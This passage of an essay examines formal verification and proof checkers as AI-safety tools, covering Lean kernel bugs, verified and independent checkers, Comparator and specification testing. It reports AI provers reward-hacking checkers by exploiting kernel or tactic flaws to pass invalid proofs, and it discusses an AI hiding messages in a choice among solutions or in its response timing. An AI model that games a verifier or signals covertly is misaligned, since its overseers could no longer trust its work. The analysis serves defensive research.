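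Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being precise. In the tank model, the water rises by at most 0.5 metres a minute, which is accurate even if it usually rises by 0.2. Ammann suggests checking each of a virus's proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. This test would err on the side of safety by rejecting some useful gene therapies.

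It is a good answer to the claim that one must simulate a whole body, but something that cannot infect a cell can still be harmful. Dickson had already mentioned sequences that someone inserts directly into a cell, and the specification that Dalrymple and colleagues propose also covers toxic substances.

Omohundro gives a different answer in the comments on Ammann's post. He says nobody had proposed an automatic test of which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Proving this is a much more realistic goal, but the 2023 paper had described AI systems that would not produce biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", so Dickson's reading of it was reasonable.

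With an approved list, the board makes the difficult judgement, not the verifier. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar point about world models in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proponents have only moved the problem, because they must still show that the model matches reality, and he would rather they studied the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That helps reviewers who want to challenge an assumption, but it helps less with a factor nobody wrote down, such as rain, because the proof succeeds without it.

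Hatfield-Dodds also thinks large models have far too many weights to reason about. Ammann largely agrees, but points out that a gatekeeper avoids the problem, as it does for the tank. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying safe behaviour faces fundamental limits, and reports that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. Such results concern the hardest cases, and Omohundro gives the usual reply that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems and can design theirs to be easy to verify.

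Dickson accuses proponents of promising failure rates of 0%. The accusation is fair to Tegmark and Omohundro, who describe hardware that is "provably physically impossible" to misuse, but not to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows a bound such as "at most a 1% chance of failure". Dickson would find a 1% estimate much less interesting than a guarantee when the failure involves a dangerous pathogen.

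Ammann thinks proofs can be useful even if they hold only for short periods. One design pairs the untrusted AI system with a simple backup controller. The verifier then has to show only that, a step or two from now, the backup could still bring the system to safety. For the tank, the backup switches the pump off. A monitor can also compare the sensor readings with the model and switch to the backup if they don't match. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks the model.

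An AI system might also hide a message in a solution that passes every check. If 1,024 plans for a power grid all meet the specification, the choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, and this choice conveys at most one bit. A commenter noted that the time the system takes to answer could also carry information.

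Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, since natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification. It suits electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proponents use closed, well-understood domains to show that the plan is feasible, but use the dangers of general AI to explain why it matters. This is the hardest objection to answer. Ammann's best reply is that the benefits of many narrow applications would add up, and that securing power and water supplies would leave a hostile AI system with fewer ways to do damage.

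### The proposal in 2025 and 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple set it up in 2024 to show that AI systems could work under mathematical guarantees in critical industries and to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

Both aims have changed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI systems because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, now the programme's director, writes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity,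 where formal methods have a record of success. In an earlier American project, verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

The thesis also takes up two of the critics' concerns. The first is that as machines do more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must audit. The second is that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system they are dealing with. Dickson had asked how anyone could tell that the machine in a proof is the one on the bench or at the other end of an internet connection. Ammann's earlier answer was cryptographic authentication on tamper-resistant hardware, but the thesis lists the problem as an open challenge.

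### Proof checkers as a training reward

Companies also use proof checkers to train AI systems. The model writes many attempts at a proof, the checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the model more likely to write attempts like the accepted ones. Dalrymple told ARIA that a trusted kernel is much harder for a model to exploit during training than a set of test cases, because a proof has to cover every case. That is right as long as the kernel has no gaps.

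Mathematicians write steps that they believe are valid, so they rarely produce the malformed input that triggers a kernel bug. A model trained on the checker's verdict, however, gets the same reward for an invalid proof that passes as for a valid one. If each attempt at a hard theorem has a one-in-a-million chance of being a valid proof and a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting a gap, the model will hit the gap about ten times as often as it finds a valid proof. If the gap allows a proof of False, the same exploit can prove any other statement, so training keeps rewarding it. If the statement to be proved is false, perhaps because of a translation error, exploiting a gap is the only way to get the reward.

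*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the condition under which training of this kind makes a model worse. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q), which falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

For example, if p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the reward goes up but the share of correct answers drops from 45% to 40%. In simulations, runs that started with the same p and q could turn out differently, depending on what the rejected answers were like. So measuring a checker's error rate before training doesn't settle whether the model will learn to exploit it.

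*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model and seven verifiers, each with one deliberate fault. While the model learned from a faulty verifier, an exact one measured the true score of the same answers. Training on one verifier that accepted too much gave a lower true score than training on the exact verifier in every repetition, and the difference was statistically significant in most. A second lenient verifier lowered the true score even more.

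*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a 2025 report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had exploited a flaw in Lean's apply? tactic that let invalid proofs compile. The flaw was in the software around the kernel, so a system that rewards successful compilation can reward invalid proofs even if the kernel is correct.

Rewards can also encourage statement gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a prover together with a model that translates mathematics into formal statements. A translation would count as correct if the prover can prove it and it helps prove other results, as the original does. Without the second requirement, the translator could earn its reward by writing trivial statements.

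### A bet on 48 hours of scrutiny

In 2026 two people who work with formal methods, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether such a flaw will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year of the announcement, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these conditions:

- It passes Comparator, the tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
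- It is flawed, but at least 48 hours pass before anyone discovers this.

The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

Both think the outcome matters for AI safety. A model that has learned to get past its developer's monitoring and Lean's kernel could probably fool many people too, and some plans for controlling AI depend on proof checkers.

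Max, who has a background in security, expects companies to train models heavily on Lean because it can grade proofs automatically, and notes that this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat. Max adds that attackers have broken systems in ways their designers never considered, for instance by exploiting the physics of memory chips. OpenAI's models have found bugs in Lean, and Max is unsure whether they found all of them in deliberate searches or came across some while cheating in training. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* attributes three of these bugs to adversarial testing.

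Thomas, who writes programs that extend Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would notice quickly. A trick that gets past the kernel tends to fail when someone checks the proof another way. Lean's frontend, for example, rejects the faulty definition from the Collatz proof. Code that tampers with Lean usually has to call a few distinctive functions, which reviewers can search for. Comparator exports the finished proof as plain data, so people can examine it without running the attacker's code. Thomas worries most about very long proofs, because a small exploit is hard to find in millions of lines.

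Thomas's reasons are strong for bugs in Lean but weaker for misstated theorems, as Thomas partly admits. A wrong definition is still valid Lean, so checking it with more tools won't produce an error. But a proof of a famous result would attract readers who check the statement first.

The result of the bet will be hard to interpret. Max could win because of an honest translation error, even if no AI system cheated. Thomas wins if a flawed proof passes but nobody finds the flaw within the year.

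## How such gaps are found and closed

Rule gaps, checker gaps and statement gaps each need their own methods. A second checker helps only with checker gaps, because it will accept the same proof if it follows the same faulty rule or receives the same wrong statement.

### Proving the rules sound

Logicians look for missing conditions by trying to prove the rules sound, one rule at a time, by induction on derivations. If a rule lacks a condition, the proof for that rule can't be completed, and the goal that remains unproved often shows which condition is missing.

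Take the fraction system that proved 2/3 = 3/5 by adding numerators and adding denominators. It allows this inference:

from a/b = a′/b′ and c/d = c′/d′, infer (a + c)/(b + d) = (a′ + c′)/(b′ + d′).

Suppose all the denominators are positive. An attempt to prove the rule sound goes as follows.

1. The premises are true, so a × b′ = a′ × b and c × d′ = c′ × d.
2. The conclusion is true if (a + c) × (b′ + d′) = (a′ + c′) × (b + d).
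3. Multiply out both sides and cancel the products that line 1 makes equal. It remains to prove that a × d′ + c × b′ = a′ × d + c′ × b.

Line 1 doesn't imply this last equation, so the proof stops here. Since a′/b′ equals a/b, there is a number k with a′ = k × a and b′ = k × b, and similarly a number m with c′ = m × c and d′ = m × d. The two sides of the last equation then differ by (m − k) × (a × d − b × c), which is 0 only if k = m or a/b = c/d. So the rule needs a side condition requiring that either the same factor expands both fractions or the two fractions being combined are equal. The false derivation met neither condition, because it replaced 1/2 by 2/4 (k = 2) but left 1/1 alone (m = 1), and 1/2 is not equal to 1/1.

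Beeson and colleagues found the fault in their pasting axiom in much the same way, when they tried to prove their axioms true in the coordinate plane.

*Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro's project to formalise Lean's rules and write a checker for them, has another example. One of its first lemmas is that if the rules give an expression a type, both use only variables that are in scope. The proof by induction is straightforward except for the rule for constants, which gives a constant whatever type the list of earlier definitions assigns to it. The rule by itself doesn't prevent that type from containing a stray variable, so Carneiro also assumes that the earlier definitions are well formed, which takes a second induction over the list. Hulin's bug in the Lean kernel, which let free variables into opaque declarations, was closely related to this case.

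A soundness proof finds gaps only if someone works through every case and updates the proof when the system changes. Carneiro's 2019 proof was for Lean 3. Lean 4 added nested inductive types and a rule that treats a record as equal to the record rebuilt from its components. According to *Lean4Lean*, these additions change the theory so much that the 2019 proof no longer applies directly, though a dissertation by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of them. Nobody had checked the soundness argument by machine as of January 2026, when Carneiro's project was the subject of the talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*.

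### What Gödel's theorem rules out

A proof that Lean's rules are sound would also show that they are consistent, because False isn't true in any model. So if they are consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove all of them sound using only those rules.

Logicians therefore use a stronger theory, as Carneiro did with ZFC and inaccessible cardinals. Roughly, each level in Lean's hierarchy of types needs one of these cardinals, so Carneiro assumed, for each whole number n, that n of them exist. Each derivation is finite, so it mentions only finitely many levels, and some n is large enough to cover them.

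Set theorists have studied this theory and much stronger ones for decades without finding a contradiction. A mathematician who trusts that record has good reason to trust the rules that the proof covers. Even without that trust, the proof shows that any contradiction in the rules would also be a contradiction in a well-known theory, so it would not be specific to Lean.

Attempting the soundness proof is useful even to someone who doubts the stronger theory, because the case for an unsound rule fails in any consistent theory. For example, the equation that blocked the proof for fractions is false for some of the numbers it has to cover, so no axiom about large sets will help.

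Gödel's theorem also allows Lean to prove that a checker for Lean follows Lean's rules. That claim is about the program and doesn't imply that the rules are consistent.

### Small kernels

The oldest protection against checker gaps is to keep the kernel small. HOL Light protects its type of theorems, a design called LCF after the proof assistant that Robin Milner and colleagues built in Edinburgh in the 1970s. Adams (*Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, 2016) counts 900 lines in HOL Light's logical core, including the library code it needs. The corresponding part of Coq 8.4 had about 13,100 lines, and Adams thought very few people fully understood it.

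HOL Light relies on its programming language, OCaml, to protect its theorems, but OCaml at the time let a program change a piece of text in memory after creating it. Adams used this to prove False:

1. Start with the theorem T, which is HOL Light's name for "true".
2. Find the text "T" in memory and change it to "F", the name for "false". The theorem now reads F.
3. Combine it with the theorem F = F to derive a new theorem, F.
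4. Change the first text back to "T".

This leaves a theorem stating that False is true, and the rest of the system looks unchanged. OCaml has since made strings immutable by default, but it also had an undocumented function that let a program pass off any value as a theorem.

Adams then showed how easy such tricks are to miss. Early in the paper, Adams presents what looks like a typical fragment of Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres. A few pages later, Adams reveals that the theorem in it is false but HOL Light accepted it anyway, and invites readers to work out how. The whole proof has about 500,000 lines, so nobody would find a change like this by reading it through.

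### Verified checkers

A stronger protection is to prove that the checker follows its rules. The most complete example is Candle, the checker used by Ramana Kumar's company. It is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler has itself been proved correct. A proof in a different proof assistant, HOL4, shows that every theorem Candle produces is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers Candle's machine code and any program a user runs inside Candle, so it rules out tricks like the altered text.

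Candle's proof still assumes a set theory strong enough to provide a model of higher-order logic, as Gödel's theorem leads one to expect, and a processor that behaves as its formal description requires. Candle checks only proofs in higher-order logic, so it can't check a Lean proof.

MetaRocq is a project to formalise Rocq inside Rocq. Its members proved that a checker for a large part of the language accepts exactly what the typing rules allow. They had to assume that all computations on well-typed expressions end. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because proving that they all end would also prove Rocq consistent. Their published proof also takes the termination check for recursive functions as given. That check caused Rocq's conflict with propositional extensionality, so the proof would not have revealed the conflict.

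Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, is at an earlier stage. It can check all of mathlib, but the proofs of its correctness cover only some representative functions. Inductive types are the largest missing piece of the theory. The work has already led Carneiro to a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel, which has since been fixed.

Verifying a Lean checker in Lean is somewhat circular, because the kernel that checks the proof of correctness is the one in doubt. This matters less than it might seem, because a proof that isn't designed to exploit a kernel bug is unlikely to trigger one, and other checkers can recheck the proof.

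### The Lean Kernel Arena

Running a second checker takes much less work than verifying one. Some neural network verifiers use the same idea and output a proof for a separate program to check. *Lean4Lean* notes that Lean 3 had several independent checkers, but that the move to Lean 4 made them all unusable.

People have since written many new checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares them, had five in February 2026, three of them complete, according to an update by Joachim Breitner in the Zulip Chat Archive. By late November, it listed 36 entries, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The site runs every checker on the same 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, but a checker may decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and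 then by speed.

Many of the invalid proofs come from real bugs. One test described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* concerns the recursor of the natural numbers, the rule for computing functions defined step by step. An exported proof file contains a recursor for each inductive type, and the checker is supposed to work out its own and compare the two. Nanoda accidentally compared the file's version with itself, so the comparison always succeeded.

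The file in this test contains a false recursor that ignores every step and returns the starting value. If addition used it, n + 1 would equal n for every n. But Chris Bailey's nanoda also has correct built-in arithmetic for particular numbers, which gives 2 + 1 = 3, so the two results together would prove 2 = 3. Nanoda now does the comparison properly and rejects the file.

In the November results, 11 of the 36 entries classified all 247 proofs correctly, and nine accepted at least one invalid proof. One of the nine, metalean-fast, still accepted the test based on Kumar's bug. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs.

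A perfect score shows that a checker avoids these particular mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about mistakes that nobody has thought of. *Lean4Lean* describes this as a limitation of testing in general, because soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong, so no test exists for them.

### How independent the checkers are

Suppose each of two checkers misses 1 in 100 soundness exploits. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 1 exploit in 10,000. If half of the second checker's mistakes are copied from the first, both miss about 1 in 200. Adams warns auditors that a second checker adds less assurance if the same team wrote it or if it shares critical code with the first.

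Many Lean checkers share code or design. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation". Sonanoda is a modified copy of nanoda that skips some comparisons to save time. Another checker, kiota, was written from scratch rather than copied from nanoda, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*.

Six of the 36 entries accepted the same invalid proof, which involves proof irrelevance and nested types. Judging by their names, the six come from four projects. These projects may have copied the same code or made the same natural mistake. An attacker who knew of this gap could get past all six with one file, so the number of checkers overstates the protection they provide.

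The checkers also all read files from lean4export, the program that writes Lean proofs out as plain data. If it exported the wrong theorem, every checker would correctly approve that theorem.

Lean's developers argue that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither kernel would reveal alone, but someone must still be able to decide which kernel is right. In November, lean4lean rejected seven of the valid proofs, including a very large one called navier-stokes-euler, so a rejection by lean4lean may only mean that lean4lean has a problem. The Arena specifies no right answer for another 30 tests. One of them is a nested definition that nanoda and lean4lean still accept, although the official kernel has rejected definitions of this kind since August.

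### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

A submitted file contains both a statement and a proof, so someone could make the proof easier by changing the statement or one of its definitions. Comparator, a tool Lean's developers built for a competition in which AI systems submit Lean proofs, guards against this.

The person who wants the proof writes a file with the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The other party submits a file with the same theorem and a proof. As Reservoir's *Comparator* explains, the program then does the following:

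1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result as plain data.
2. It checks that the theorem, and everything its statement refers to, is the same in both files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It runs the submitted proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for it, through nanoda.

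If the submitted file redefined "prime" so that 9 counted as a prime, step 2 would fail.

The guarantee holds only if the trusted file and its imports are trustworthy, the sandbox works, and at least one of the kernels rejects the bad proof. The user must also not have compiled the submission beforehand, because that might have let it alter the trusted file.

Two of the five soundness bugs fixed in Lean 4.33.0 could get past Comparator when it used only Lean's kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference, also running an external checker such as nanoda protected users from both bugs, though the Collatz proof showed that nanoda has to be up to date.

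Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement is a good one. Some problems leave a definition for the solver to fill in. One might ask for a statement S and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when S is. The intended answer is S = True or S = False, but a solver could let S be the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a further check of all such answers, possibly by a person.

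### Testing a specification

Specifications are open to testing, just as programs are. Consider a program that searches a list of numbers and returns the position of a given number, or "absent". It uses binary search, which looks at the middle item, discards the half that can't contain the number, and repeats. Someone specifies it like this:

- Premise: for any positions i and j, item i is less than item j.
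- Requirement: if the program returns a position, the item there is the number it was looking for.

The premise is supposed to mean that the list is in ascending order without repeats. The simplest test is to try it on an ordinary list, such as 2, 5, 9. The premise is false for this list because i and j can both be 1, and 2 is not less than 2. The condition "if i comes before j" is missing. Only the empty list satisfies the premise as written, so a proof of correctness would cover only searches of the empty list.

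A tool that checks only whether the premises can be true would not have detected the gap, because the empty list makes them true. A good test for vacuity therefore uses an example of the kind people care about.

With the premise corrected, one can test the requirement by listing the answers it allows. When the program looks for 5 in the list 2, 5, 9, the possible answers are positions 1, 2 and 3, and "absent". The requirement allows both 2 and "absent", so it needs a second part, that the program may answer "absent" only if the number is not in the list. The requirement then allows exactly one answer for each input.

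Trying to prove an expected consequence of the specification can also reveal the same fault. In this example, any program that meets the specification should return 2, which follows from the full specification but not from the first requirement alone. The mathematicians who worked on Erdős Problem 707 did something similar when they proved extra facts about their definitions.

*Mutation testing* means breaking the program on purpose to see whether the specification still allows it. Here are four broken versions of the search:

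| Deliberate fault | First requirement only | Both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| It always answers "absent" | allowed | ruled out |
| It never looks at the last item | allowed | ruled out |
| It returns the position after the right one | ruled out | ruled out |
| It returns 1 when the number is absent | ruled out | ruled out |

The first requirement alone catches two of the four, and together the two requirements catch all four. Fonseca and colleagues used the same method on IronFleet. They disabled its handling of repeated requests, and the program still passed verification.

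Another way to find a gap is to change the specification, for example by deleting a premise, and check whether the proof still goes through. Binary search works only on sorted lists, so a proof that it works should need the premise that the list is sorted. But if the program compares the item with the number before returning a position, it meets the first requirement on any list. If the proof goes through without the premise, there is good reason to suspect that the requirement is too weak.

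A mutation test is more informative when the altered program passes than when the proof fails. If the program passes, either the specification is too loose or the change was harmless, and a person can decide which. If the proof fails, the specification may rule out the altered program, or the proof may just not fit it, having been written for the original.

Few measurements exist of how many bad statements such tests find. The automatic checks in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found hundreds of defects, but that count doesn't show how many they missed. The AI judges that Zhang and colleagues used agreed with the majority of human reviewers about 92% of the time, though this measures agreement more than accuracy.

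### Auditing definitions and axioms

Tests can miss a definition that is wrong only in unusual cases, so somebody still has to read the definitions. Adams proposed that an outside expert audit every major formal proof. The auditor would not assume that the team was competent or honest, and would build a case that the proof is complete, as engineers build a case that critical equipment is safe.

An auditor can't read half a million lines of proof scripts, so Adams recommends inspecting the state of the proof assistant after it has processed them. The auditor can then print the final theorem, list every axiom, and trace the definitions used in the theorem back to basic notions. This takes far less time than reading the proofs, and it covers any axiom or definition that the scripts added. The method works only if the system records this information reliably. HOL Light, for example, did not record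 how a user had defined new types, so an auditor had to look for those definitions in the scripts.

The display can also mislead an auditor. HOL Light allowed any text as a variable name. Adams named a variable "!y. y" and proved the trivial theorem that there is an x equal to that variable. Because HOL Light writes "for every y" as "!y.", the theorem appeared on the screen as "there is an x such that every y equals x", which is false for numbers. The kernel had correctly proved a true statement, but anyone who read it on the screen would have understood a different one.

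Large proofs may also come in several pieces. The final Flyspeck theorem is that Kepler's conjecture follows from two other results, a classification of certain graphs and a long list of inequalities. The team proved the classification in Isabelle and the inequalities in about 600 separate runs of HOL Light. An auditor has to check that these results are the ones the final theorem assumes. If a word were defined differently from one run to the next, every piece could be valid and the conjecture would still be unproved.

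### Which method finds which gap

| Method | Rule gap | Checker gap | Statement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness proof | Yes, if someone completes every case | No | No |
| Small LCF kernel | No | Makes them rarer | No |
| Verified checker | No, unless the rules also have a soundness proof | Yes, in the verified parts | No |
| Independent checker | No, if it follows the same rules | Yes, unless it has the same bug | No |
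| Comparator | Only unapproved axioms | Only if one of its kernels rejects the proof | Only if the submission changes the trusted statement |
| Tests of the specification | No | No | Often |
| Audit of definitions and axioms | Some bad axioms | No | Yes, if the auditor notices |
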